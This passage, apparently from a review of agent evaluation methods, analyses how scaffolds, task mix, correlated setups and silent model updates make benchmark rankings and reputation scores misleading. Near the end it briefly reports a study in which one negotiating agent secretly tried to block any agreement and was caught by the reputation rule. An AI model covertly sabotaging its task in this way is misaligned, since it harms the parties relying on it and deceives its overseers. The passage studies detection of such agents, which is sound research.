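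Liu and Han found no sign that any scaffold reliably beats the others on particular tasks, but all three scaffolds they compared can edit code and run commands. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard mostly compares a generalist scaffold with one built for the benchmark. A scaffold that lacks a tool needed for some tasks would fail those tasks with every model, which would produce this kind of interaction between scaffold and task.

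### One benchmark or nine

With several benchmarks, a model's advantage on one of them is also error for anyone who wants a general ranking. For n_b benchmarks with nᵢ tasks each, the formula is

V(M) / [V(M) + V(BM)/n_b + V(MA)/nₐ + V(BMA)/(n_b nₐ) + V(IM)/(n_b nᵢ) + V(e)/(n_b nᵢ nₐ)],

where B stands for benchmarks. Using more benchmarks reduces every error term except V(MA)/nₐ. With the standard deviations above, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the reliability is 0.46 for one benchmark and 0.76 for nine.

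For a realistic number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project almost the same values: 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine with the same total number of tasks. The chance that two randomly chosen models are ranked in the wrong order falls from about 27% to 17%. An analysis of 13 benchmarks from another collection, the Harbor Index, showed the same pattern.

Broad coverage can also save money. Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of 0.71. As a check, they repeatedly drew 15 random tasks per benchmark and ranked the models by average score. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all the tasks, and the same model came first in 83% of the draws. So the smaller sample keeps most of the information in the full one, though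 both could be wrong in the same way.

The choice of benchmarks matters, however. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the combined reliability more than removing any other benchmark, mainly because its own specialised scaffold separates the models well. A general ranking is useful mainly to people with varied work. An airline that needs a customer-service agent, for example, would learn more from tasks like its own than from nine unrelated benchmarks.

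### Predicting results on other benchmarks

If the analysis isolates general differences between models, its estimates should predict results on other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues tested this on four outside benchmarks: BFCL v4 (calling functions), Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Verified and τ²-Bench. They compared the adjusted model effect with each model's plain average leaderboard score as predictors. Before predicting results on SWE-bench Verified and τ²-Bench, they removed the respective related leaderboard benchmark from the data.

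They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.79 for the adjusted effect and 0.46 for the plain average, and the adjusted effect did better on all four benchmarks. If there are no ties, the rankings agreed on about 89% of pairs for the adjusted effect and 73% for the plain average.

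The four comparisons involved only 6, 7, 7 and 20 models, and the 95% intervals for all four differences included zero. A combined analysis of 52 results from all the benchmarks gave 0.63 for the adjusted effect and 0.43 for the plain average. The advantage is probably real, given how consistent it is, but its size is uncertain.

Part of it may arise because a plain average is a poor measure when models attempt different benchmarks. Only nine of the 54 models appear on all nine benchmarks, so a model that skipped the hardest ones could have a misleadingly high average. The adjusted effect corrects for both benchmark difficulty and scaffold, and the test doesn't show how much each correction contributes.

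### Too few scaffolds

The data is weakest in its coverage of scaffolds. Each benchmark has results from only two or three scaffolds, 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, and 12 of the 54 models ran in only one scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026), which splits the results of two coding benchmarks in a similar way, has the same problem.

The gaps matter most for the model × scaffold interaction, which can be measured only when the same model runs in more than one scaffold. USACO has 13 models in 14 model–scaffold pairs, so just one model ran in both scaffolds. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 24 models in 26 pairs. With so little overlap, the Bayesian method's assumptions strongly influence the result. The variance shares from the non-Bayesian method imply a reliability for ranking models of about 0.85 instead of 0.54 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, and 0 instead of 0.375 on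 USACO.

The published intervals are also wide. For inter-scaffold reliability, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the two benchmarks still seem to differ. In the combined analysis, many pairs of models ranked next to each other were almost equally likely to belong in either order.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to safety scores for five models in four scaffolds on four benchmarks. The estimated reliability of the resulting ranking was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be anywhere from useless to good.

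All of Hardy and colleagues' main estimates are in log-odds, which can make differences look larger than they would in percentages. On SciCode, the reliability for models was 0.811, which suggests that the models may differ consistently. But every model solved less than 10% of the tasks, so a customer would see any of them fail on nearly all tasks.

The scaffolds aren't a random sample either, since several were built for the benchmark they ran on. Liu and Han's results suggest that the model × scaffold interaction is usually smaller among well-maintained coding scaffolds, so a ranking of models across those scaffolds would probably be more reliable than the figure for SWE-bench Verified Mini implies.

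## Is the spread within an agent larger than the spread between agents?

Changing the scaffold around one model can change its score by more than the gap between first and thirtieth place on SWE-bench Verified. However, a different analysis of the same leaderboard attributes most of the differences between entries to the model and much less to the scaffold. Both analyses treat the model as the agent, so a change of scaffold counts as variation within an agent. The two findings can both be true because the analyses compare different agents and measure spread differently.

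### One model in nine scaffolds

Liu, Liu and colleagues examined 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified (*Coding Agents Have Converged*, 2026). Only 61 name a single model clearly enough to use. For those, they identified which model ran in which scaffold and averaged repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 had a range of 19.8 points across eight scaffolds, and the median range for all models with at least two scaffolds was 15.6 points. The top thirty entries span only 8.8 points, from 352 to 396 tasks.

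Some of the variation within a model occurs between submissions that name the same scaffold. Teams submitted five of the model-scaffold pairs more than once, and the scores of these repeats differed by a median of 5.4 points. The software company EPAM entered its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. This range of 23.2 points is probably due to EPAM improving the scaffold between entries.

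The leading agents also solve nearly the same tasks. For each pair of agents, Liu and colleagues calculated the share of the weaker agent's solved tasks that the stronger one also solved. Among the 16 agents with at least 370 successes, the median share was 0.935. It would be 0.774 if each agent's successes were a random selection of tasks. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could affect their order.

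A customer would therefore gain little by sending each task to a different leading agent. Together, the top ten agents solved 449 tasks, 10.6 percentage points more than the best agent alone. Repeated attempts by a single agent can add as much. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in an average run and 76.2% at least once in five runs, although it had more room to improve because it started with more unsolved tasks.

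Agents next to each other in the ranking are too close to tell apart. Typically, there are 61 tasks on which exactly one of the two succeeds, but their totals differ by only one task. If each of those 61 tasks were equally likely to favour either agent, the gap would have to reach about 15 tasks (1.96 × √61) to be statistically significant. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty differs significantly by this test.

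### The model's share of the variance

Bulut analysed 166 entries on SWE-bench Verified and 143 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a shorter version of the log-odds sum:

log-odds of success = baseline + model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty.

The pair term is the part of an entry's ability that remains after accounting for the separate effects of its model and scaffold. It includes the interaction between the two, chance, and any differences that their names don't show, such as scaffold versions. The table shows each term's share of the variance in ability, with 95% bootstrap intervals where Bulut gives them.

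| Data | Entries | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one named model | 109 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed | 35 | 81% (54 to 93%) | 14% (2 to 39%) | 5% (2 to 14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all | 143 | 88% (82 to 93%) | 8% (4 to 14%) | 4% (2 to 6%) |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models ran in only one scaffold and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. With so little overlap, the split between model and scaffold depends more on the method's assumptions than on the data. For the third row, Bulut kept only entries whose model ran in at least two scaffolds and whose scaffold ran at least two models.

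The model's share probably also rises from 53% to 81% because the models in the crossed entries seem to differ more in ability. That would raise the share even if the scaffolds mattered just as much. The estimated variance between models is 1.66 for all entries and 5.11 for the crossed ones, while the scaffold variance (1.19 and 0.85) and the pair variance (0.29 and 0.31) change much less, so the total variance in ability doubles. If the crossed entries had a model variance of 1.66 and their other two variances stayed the same, the model's share would be 59%.

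Bulut also predicted the success rates of entries left out of the analysis. For 36 SWE-bench entries whose model and scaffold had both appeared elsewhere but never together, the predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. Averaging the same model's other entries gave an error of 7.2 points, so knowing the scaffold didn't help. On Terminal-Bench, knowing the scaffold helped slightly, reducing the error from 4.9 points to 4.1. Guessing the overall average would have been off by 18 to 19 points on either benchmark.

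A prediction that is off by 7.4 points can separate strong entries from weak ones, but it is of little use within the top thirty, which span 8.8 points.

### Ranges and variances

A range, such as the spread between prompt formats, grows with the number of results, but a variance doesn't. One model's range across scaffolds can therefore be wide even when scaffolds account for a small share of the variance.

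On Terminal-Bench, scaffold and pair together have a variance of 0.32, or a standard deviation of 0.57 log-odds. The highest and lowest of nine random draws from a normal distribution differ by 2.97 standard deviations on average, which here is 1.68 log-odds. On a task that a model solves half the time in an average scaffold, that is the difference between 30% and 70%. So a typical model could have a 40-point range on such a task across nine scaffolds, even though models account for 88% of the variance. (Its score on the whole benchmark would vary less, because many tasks are easy or nearly impossible in any scaffold.)

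Chance also widens a range of scores, especially when there are few tasks. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tau-bench tasks without changing anything, it solved two more tasks than before, which is half the largest difference they found between scaffolds.

The 8.8-point span of the top thirty is also a poor measure of how much agents differ, because those entries were selected for high scores, which makes their scores similar. All 134 entries span 78.8 points, from 2 tasks solved to 396. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 317 tasks even in its best scaffold, well short of thirtieth place, so the 29.8-point range and the 8.8-point range describe different parts of the leaderboard.

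For a fairer comparison, Liu and colleagues found a median range of 12.0 points between different models in the same scaffold and 15.6 points between different scaffolds around the same model. The two ranges are similar by this measure, but teams mostly choose models that are good at the time, which probably narrows the range between models.

The answer also depends on the benchmark. Terminal-Bench runs every entry through the same testing software and calls for five attempts at each task, which leaves less room for chance and hidden differences. In Hardy and colleagues' nine benchmarks, which often compare a generalist scaffold with a specialised one, the standard deviations for models and scaffolds were almost equal.

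### Do model and scaffold effects add up?

If a good scaffold helped every model equally, a buyer could choose the best model and the best scaffold separately. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) assume that scaffolds do help equally. They give each model and each scaffold an ability score, then add the two scores and subtract the task's difficulty to get the log-odds of success.

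Ge and colleagues' method predicts the results of untried pairs well. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Predictions based only on how often other agents solved each task scored 0.852 and 0.839. They conclude that the two abilities add up without interacting, but warn that this may not last as developers train models alongside particular scaffolds.

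The high AUC is weak evidence for that conclusion. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues also tried using only the larger of the two abilities, or only the smaller, instead of their sum. Both alternatives imply strong interactions. If only the smaller ability counted, for example, a better scaffold wouldn't help a model that was already the weaker part. Yet both had an AUC of 0.937, almost the same as the sum's 0.939. AUC hardly differs between these rules, probably because most of the predictive power comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Also, 46 of the 72 scaffolds in a combined analysis of four benchmarks appear only once, so their data can't provide evidence against the sum.

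Bulut tested additivity by removing the pair term, which made the fit clearly worse on both benchmarks. This doesn't prove that there are interactions, because the pair term also absorbs chance and hidden differences, but the size of the term limits how large they could be. On Terminal-Bench its standard deviation is 0.31 log-odds, so an entry one standard deviation better than the sum predicts would solve 58% of the tasks it was expected to solve half the time.

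Liu and colleagues checked, in nine sets of two models and two scaffolds, whether the gap between the scaffolds was the same for both models. EPAM's agent beat another scaffold, Agentless, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o, a swing of 15.1 points. In six of the nine sets, the gap differed significantly between the models even after a correction for multiple tests.

Those tests account for chance in task selection, but not for how much a score would change if a team submitted the same pair again. If repeat submissions typically differ by 5.4 points, each score has a standard deviation of roughly 5.7 points. An interaction calculated from four such scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a swing of 15.1 points wouldn't be unusual. This estimate rests on only five repeated pairs, but they are enough to suggest that the published tests overstate significance.

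Bjarnason and colleagues' ten-run averages show a much clearer interaction between model and scaffold. Devstral-2 led DeepSWE-preview by 32 points in the nano-agent scaffold but by only half a point in R2E-Gym, where DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it. Large interactions therefore exist, but reversals in model order seem uncommon on the public leaderboard. Bulut found 15 cases there in which the same two models ran in the same two scaffolds, and the models' order reversed in only two, both with small gaps.

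### Stable rankings and unstable scores

A new scaffold could shift every model's score without changing the models' ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a pattern like this on agent benchmarks. The study aimed to save money by running new agents on only some of the tasks. It chose those tasks using earlier agents' results, then used each new agent's results on them to predict its rank and score on the full benchmark.

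When the new agents used a scaffold that was missing from the earlier data, the predicted ranking still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The predicted scores were less accurate, explaining 65% of the variation in the real scores, down from 90% when the earlier data could include the same scaffold. These figures are for the best method of choosing tasks on each benchmark, and the averages over all methods are lower.

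Ndzomga suggests a simple explanation. Suppose a change of scaffold turns a predicted score x into roughly

a × x + b.

The order stays the same for any positive a, but the predicted scores are right only if a is close to 1 and b is close to 0.

However, this study shows only that results on part of a benchmark can predict rankings on the whole, and doesn't test whether a model keeps its rank in another scaffold. Each new agent had already attempted some of the tasks in its own scaffold, and those tasks also count towards the full score. On Online-Mind2Web, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings in a new scaffold was above 0.90, although Hardy and colleagues report an agreement of only 0.151 between scaffolds about which models are better on that benchmark.

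Bulut's analysis of Terminal-Bench is a more direct test. For 25 models on the leaderboard, there were results both in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own reference scaffold, and in other scaffolds. Bulut estimated each model's ability from the other scaffolds alone and found a correlation of 0.95 with the models' results in Terminus 2. On this benchmark, models that do better in other scaffolds also tend to do better in Terminus 2, at least across a wide range of models.

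### A fully crossed experiment

Teams on leaderboards choose their model and scaffold together, and a strong engineering team may both pick the best model and build a better scaffold. No statistical method can fully correct for this. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, avoided the problem by running every combination themselves. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds and eight scientific domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The study took more than 25,000 runs.

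One study measured each model's knowledge and reasoning in each domain with separate questions, then used the results to predict success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the study's statistical model explained, and the domain and breadth of the problem accounted for 30.1%. The scaffold accounted for 1.5%, and the length of the tool descriptions for 0.1%.

The crossed design removes the confounding, but these shares still depend on what the researchers chose to compare. The two scaffolds, ReAct and one based on structured tool calls, differ only in how the model writes its actions. The three models differ much more, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the format of tool calls mattered little for these models, but weaker evidence about scaffolds that manage context or recover from errors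 differently. The result for tool descriptions is similarly narrow, because the longer versions only added accurate detail.

### Strong, weak and near-equal models

The model's share of the variance always depends on which models are in the comparison. On Terminal-Bench, the variance between models is 2.40 and the combined variance of scaffold and pair is 0.32, so the share is

2.40 / (2.40 + 0.32) = 88%.

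That leaderboard includes models of very different strength. Suppose a buyer considers only near-equal models, with a variance of 0.09, and that scaffolds matter as much as before. The share is then

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.32) = 22%.

Nothing about the scaffolds has changed, but most of the variation is now within models instead of between them.

The table adds two intermediate cases, based on Ge and colleagues' ability estimates for the best models in their data. It also gives the chance that the weaker of two randomly chosen models looks better, which is higher if the two models run in different scaffolds. The calculation assumes normal distributions and enough tasks to make other errors negligible.

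| Models compared | Variance between models | Model's share | Wrong order, different scaffolds | Wrong order, same scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.40 | 88% | 11% | 6% |
| Ge and colleagues' top 15 | 0.40 | 56% | 23% | 15% |
| Ge and colleagues' top five | 0.14 | 31% | 31% | 22% |
| Near-equal models | 0.09 | 22% | 34% | 26% |

A buyer who also considers only good scaffolds would reduce the scaffold variance, so the model's share could be higher than in the table. In controlled tests, Liu and Han found little difference between three well-maintained coding scaffolds.

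With complete systems, too, the result depends on which ones are compared. Liu and colleagues calculated KR-20, a reliability coefficient that estimates how closely scores on two similar sets of tasks would agree. On the same SWE-bench Verified tasks, it was 0.994 for all 134 entries, 0.940 for the top fifty, 0.722 for the top twenty and 0.475 for the top ten.

Chance alone could produce much of the spread among the top thirty agents, whose scores span 8.8 points. If thirty identical agents each attempted the benchmark once, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, their scores would span about six points on average. Strong agents' scores probably vary somewhat less between runs, but even a standard deviation of one point would give an average span of about four points.

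If the record is for a complete, fixed system rather than a model, the variance between agents on Terminal-Bench rises from 2.40 to 2.72, because it then includes the variance from the scaffold and from the pairing of model and scaffold.

### Effect sizes side by side

The table lists the main measurements of each source of variation. Few share the same scale, tasks or models, so the last column shows whether each can be compared with the differences between agents.

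| What changes | Measured effect | Source | Comparable with differences between agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Ten identical passes span 2.2 to 6.0 points | Bjarnason and colleagues | Yes, on SWE-bench Verified |
| Scaffold, controlled tests | Mostly within 5 points, but 8 to 9 for one model | Liu and Han | Yes, on SWE-bench Verified |
| Scaffold, public entries | One model spans 15.6 points (median) or 29.8 (maximum) | Liu and colleagues | Roughly, since dates and versions also differ |
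| Scaffold and pair, public entries | Standard deviation of 0.57 log-odds, against 1.55 between models | Bulut | Yes, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| Wording, same meaning | Success falls by 6 to 9 points | Gupta | No, only 20 easy tasks and two old models |
| Tool names and descriptions | Success rises by 2 points (light changes) or falls by 14 (heavy ones) | Zheng and colleagues | No, single tool calls |
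| Instructions, context or tools, with information removed, added or falsified | Average score falls from 70.3 to 55.0 and from 25.0 to 18.4 | Xu and colleagues | Only within that study, since the edits change what the agent knows |
| Task | Standard deviation of 2.41 log-odds within a benchmark, against 0.78 between models | Hardy and colleagues | Yes, across nine benchmarks |

The task has by far the largest effect. In Hardy and colleagues' data, a task one standard deviation easier than average raises the success rate from 50% to 92%, while a model one standard deviation better raises it to 69%. Measured this way, the spread within an agent is larger than the spread between agents, though most of the task effect is common to all agents and does not change their ranking.

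The difference between strong and weak models is usually much larger than the spread from rerunning an agent or changing its scaffold, but differences among the leading models are often smaller than both.

The evidence on wording and tools is too patchy for a general answer. But Xu and colleagues' study allows a comparison on the same tasks, because all ten models ran in one scaffold. On APEX-Agents, the standard deviation across models was 15 points for the original scores and 12.5 for the points lost when information was altered. A model's tolerance for bad information therefore mattered almost as much as its original score. On Toolathlon the two figures were 8.0 and 1.9, so the original scores were a much better guide to how the models compared after the changes.

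## What a single reputation score gets wrong

A customer who picks an agent by its reputation score assumes that the score applies to the job at hand. *AgentReputation* (2026), a framework for agents that develop software, argues that a single score "dangerously conflates" different contexts. Some designs still rely on one. In *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) assign each task using a reputation number, a list of the agent's abilities and its current workload. How misleading such a number is depends on how the new job differs from the old ones, and the beta rule is simple enough to allow an exact calculation.

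### A client with different work

Suppose an agent succeeds at tasks of type k with probability pₖ, and type k made up a share wₖ of its past tasks. As the record grows, the beta rule's estimate approaches the average success rate for that mix, Σ wₖpₖ, where Σ means the sum over all types. A new client whose work has shares vₖ will get Σ vₖpₖ instead. As a forecast for this client, the score is therefore off by

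Σ (wₖ − vₖ) pₖ.

With two types, the error is the change in one type's share times the difference between the agent's two success rates.

The table shows two agents after 1,000 tasks each, of which 80% were coding tasks and 20% were web tasks. The new client's tasks are 20% coding and 80% web.

| Agent | Coding | Web | Score (standard deviation) | Success for the new client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
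| A | 95% | 55% | 0.87 (0.01) | 63% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 0.80 (0.01) | 80% |

A's score is 24 points too high for this client (0.6 × 0.4), while B's is accurate. Going by these scores, the client would choose A and do 17 points worse than with B. A is the better choice only when web tasks make up less than 37.5% of a client's tasks.

More results make this worse. Under the beta rule, B would still have about a 10% chance of being the better agent after 100 tasks, but less than a one in 10,000 chance after 1,000. The standard deviation of 0.01 is correct for A's average on the old mix, but the client would read it as a margin of error for the new mix. In this example, the change of mix makes the forecast, the ranking and the stated confidence wrong.

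If one agent is better than another at both easy and hard tasks, it is the right choice for any client, but a client can reliably tell this from their scores only if both agents were scored on the same mix of tasks. Suppose agent C succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and agent D at 80% and 40%. If 80% of C's past tasks were hard and 80% of D's were easy, C scores 0.58 and D scores 0.72, although C is better at both. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

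In a marketplace, agents and clients choose each other, so an owner could raise an agent's score just by turning down hard jobs. This can't happen on a benchmark where every agent faces the same tasks.

### How unrepresentative existing records are

Even within one benchmark, an agent's score depends on the mix of tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculates the scores of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified so that each of the benchmark's 12 software projects counts equally, however many tasks it contributes. Scores changed by up to 12.0 percentage points. One leading submission fell from 79.2% to 76.8%, with an interval from 69.0% to 83.3%. Most of the 45 pairs among the top ten had no clear order under the new weights.

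Some of these changes are noise, because a project with few tasks now counts as much as one with many. But a client might need a contract reviewed, which would differ much more from the tasks in this record than repairing another Python project would.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared agent benchmarks with the US labour market. A language model matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to occupations, agreeing with human annotators about 90% of the time. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Management accounted for 1.4% of the matched examples and law for 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work are digital.

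Wang and colleagues think benchmark makers favour work with clear instructions and easily checked results. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so agents are probably better at the kinds of work common in benchmarks than at other kinds. If so, a score based on benchmark results will usually be too high for clients who need other kinds of work done. Records from paid jobs would cover a different mix of tasks, which the study didn't measure.

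### Gans's model of benchmarks and use

The economist Joshua Gans models this gap formally in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In his model, an organisation chooses an AI system by its benchmark score but has its own mix of tasks. His main result is that the system's losses in use exceed its losses on the benchmark exactly when the organisation's most-used tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

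The formula for the task-mix error leads to the same result. If Lₖ is the average loss on a task of type k, then

loss in use − loss on the benchmark = Σ (vₖ − wₖ) Lₖ.

This equals the covariance between vₖ/wₖ and Lₖ when each type is weighted by its benchmark share wₖ. The ratio vₖ/wₖ is how heavily the organisation uses a type relative to the benchmark. For the client in the example, the ratio is 0.25 for coding and 4 for web tasks. Agent A fails 5% of the time on coding and 45% on the web, so the covariance is again 0.24. "Most-used" must therefore mean most used relative to the benchmark. If an agent is bad at coding and the benchmark consists mostly of coding, the agent's failures won't surprise a software company.

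Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a more specific reason to expect disappointment. It compares a model's abilities to a bridge, with pylons at the points the model knows and planks in between, where it has to interpolate. Longer spans are more dangerous. If spans of two and eight metres alternate, their average length is five metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is

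0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

A user who can tolerate an average of six metres would wrongly accept the bridge based on the engineer's figure. This error is an example of the inspection paradox, in which a point chosen at random is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

In general, the experienced average is the plain average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the span lengths divided by their mean. For the bridge, CV is 0.6 and the multiplier is 1.36. If the pylons stand at random points, CV is 1 and the multiplier is 2. In Gans's model the expected squared error is proportional to the length of the span, so with randomly placed pylons a benchmark with one question per span would show half the error that users experience. Doubling the number of pylons would halve every span but leave the multiplier unchanged. A better model would make fewer errors,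 but its benchmark would still understate the error users experience by the same factor.

The factor of two depends on the benchmark giving short and long spans equal weight. A benchmark that drew its tasks the way users do would not have this error, and Gans suggests this as one remedy. Both papers are theoretical, so they don't show how large the gap is for real agents. In the bridge model, agents never do better in use than on the benchmark, but the more general result allows them to. For example, a client with only coding tasks would get 95% from agent A, eight points more than the agent's score.

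### Many results from few setups

A long record can contain little information even if the mix of tasks never changes. A setup here means one combination of instructions, tools, scaffold and kind of job, such as a single client's account. Tasks in the same setup tend to succeed or fail together because the same conditions help or hamper the agent in each. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same problem in reading tests with several questions per passage, where an examiner learns less from ten questions on one passage than from one question on each of ten passages.

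Let ρ be the correlation between two results from the same setup. If the average success rate is 80% and ρ is 0.1, one success in a setup raises the chance of success on another task there to 82%, and one failure lowers it to 72%. These changes are small, but they add up over many results.

A single result has variance p(1 − p). The average of m results from one setup has variance

p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m],

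and averaging over K such setups divides this by K. With N = K × m results in total, the record is therefore as informative about the average as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent results. For 1,000 results from 20 setups of 50, that is 1,000/5.9, or about 170. The standard deviation of the estimated average is 3.1 percentage points, but the beta rule would put it at 1.3.

More results from the same 20 setups would hardly help, because the effective number of results cannot exceed K/ρ, which is 200 here. Spreading the 1,000 results over 100 setups would raise the effective number to about 530.

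A client with a new setup faces more uncertainty still. The success rates of individual setups have a standard deviation of

√(ρ × p(1 − p)) = √(0.1 × 0.16) ≈ 0.13,

which is ten times the beta rule's figure and doesn't shrink as the record grows. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes a model suited to this case, in which each group of tasks has its own success rate scattered around the overall one. If these rates follow a beta distribution, about 8% of new setups would have a success rate below 60%, although the agent's average is 80%.

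Clustering makes the stated confidence too high, although 80% is still the best guess for a new setup picked at random. This overconfidence can also mislead a buyer about how agents rank. Suppose two agents have scores near 0.8 that are five percentage points apart, each based on results from its own 20 setups. The beta rule would put the chance that they are in the wrong order at about one in 400, but the actual chance is about one in eight.

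### How strong the correlation is

A correlation of 0.1 is plausible for agents. Bulut estimates a standard deviation of 0.57 log-odds for scaffold and pairing on Terminal-Bench. This implies a correlation of about 0.07 on tasks that a model solves half the time in an average scaffold. The correlation would be higher if the setups also differed in the kind of work.

Repeated runs of one task are far more alike than runs of different tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each question of the research benchmark GAIA. The correlation between runs of the same question was 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions and 0.75 to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easier two levels. At 0.75, fifty runs of one question provide only as much information as 1.3 runs of different questions, so when an agent does the same job for the same client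 every day, we learn very little about its other work.

For the same reason, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend testing more tasks instead of repeating the same ones. If results vary five times as much between tasks as between runs of the same task, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks have a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread over 10. But their formula for a confidence interval divides by the total number of runs, which wrongly treats them as independent. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.7 between runs of the same question, the resulting standard error is almost seven times too small for predicting success on new questions.

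Asking a language model to grade the same work several times has the same weakness. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on the benchmark VerifyBench, ten ratings of one item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. At that rate, a registry that collects ten such grades for each job has less than twice as much evidence as it would from a single grade.

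A reputation system could estimate ρ and widen its margins of error, but only if it had data from enough setups. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), the standard corrections still understate the error when a benchmark draws on only a few sources. With only one source, the data contain no information about how much sources differ, just as the record of an agent that has worked for only one client contains no information about how much its success varies between clients.

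### One name, several systems

A record can also mix results from different systems, because providers change models under the same name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI developers disclose about such changes. DeepSeek used the identifier `deepseek-chat` for ten successive documented releases over 19 months. All nine developers also offer identifiers for particular versions, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the system they are using is the one the developer evaluated.

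DeepSeek announced its changes, so a careful registry could have started a new record each time. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" only for changes that providers don't disclose, which can include new system prompts, safety filters or rules for routing requests between models. Even putting a date in the model's name may not prevent silent updates. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) asks whether an endpoint still labeled `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` has the same configuration as when it was last evaluated. Tests designed to distinguish between two models tend to average out small changes within a single model.

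Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of its first 900 tasks, and a change then lowers its success rate to 70%. After another 100 tasks its score is still 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A forecast based on that score is too high, and the small standard deviation makes it look more certain than it is. The score comes within five points of the new success rate only after 2,700 tasks at that rate. Until the score falls far enough, the agent also ranks above an unchanged rival whose success rate is between 70% and 88%, although the rival is now better.

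A forgetting factor reduces the influence of old results sooner, but it makes the score noisier. With a factor of 0.9, the weight of all results from before the change falls to about an eighth after 20 tasks. The score then depends on so few results that its standard deviation is around 12 points.

Better records are technically feasible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, and keeps old versions available. A registry could store that code with each result. It would also need to record the client's prompts, tools and scaffold, since these can change while the hosted model stays the same.

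### When one number is enough

The beta rule works as intended for a fixed system with a stable mix of tasks and setups. A company that uses one agent for one steady stream of work, such as sorting incoming invoices, may come close to this. It doesn't need separate scores for kinds of work it never gives the agent.

A single score can also rank agents correctly even when it predicts their success rates poorly, provided the agents' performance differs enough. If two agents have the same mix of past work, a new mix reverses their order only if it changes their relative performance by more than the original lead. A strong general factor makes large reversals rare. Sarker and colleagues studied an extreme case, in which one of five negotiating agents secretly tried to prevent any agreement. The beta rule reliably identified the saboteur in every version of the experiment. However, the saboteur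 had different aims from the other agents, which is a much bigger difference than a few points of ability.

Agents in a real market may not stay far apart in ability. Once the weak ones have left, the leaders are hard to separate by reputation score, the same problem Hardy and colleagues warn of in benchmarks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds that an agent with a high overall reputation may still lack the trust that a particular high-stakes task requires, so even a correct high rank is not always enough.

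*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) measures what a buyer loses by relying on one overall score. Xia and Wang used published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, and sorted 168 tasks by the main app involved. The agent with the best overall score succeeded at 48.8% of the tasks. Using the best agent for each of the seven apps would have raised this to 54.2%. On a harder set of 380 tasks, compared by a graded score instead of success rate, the gain was only one point.

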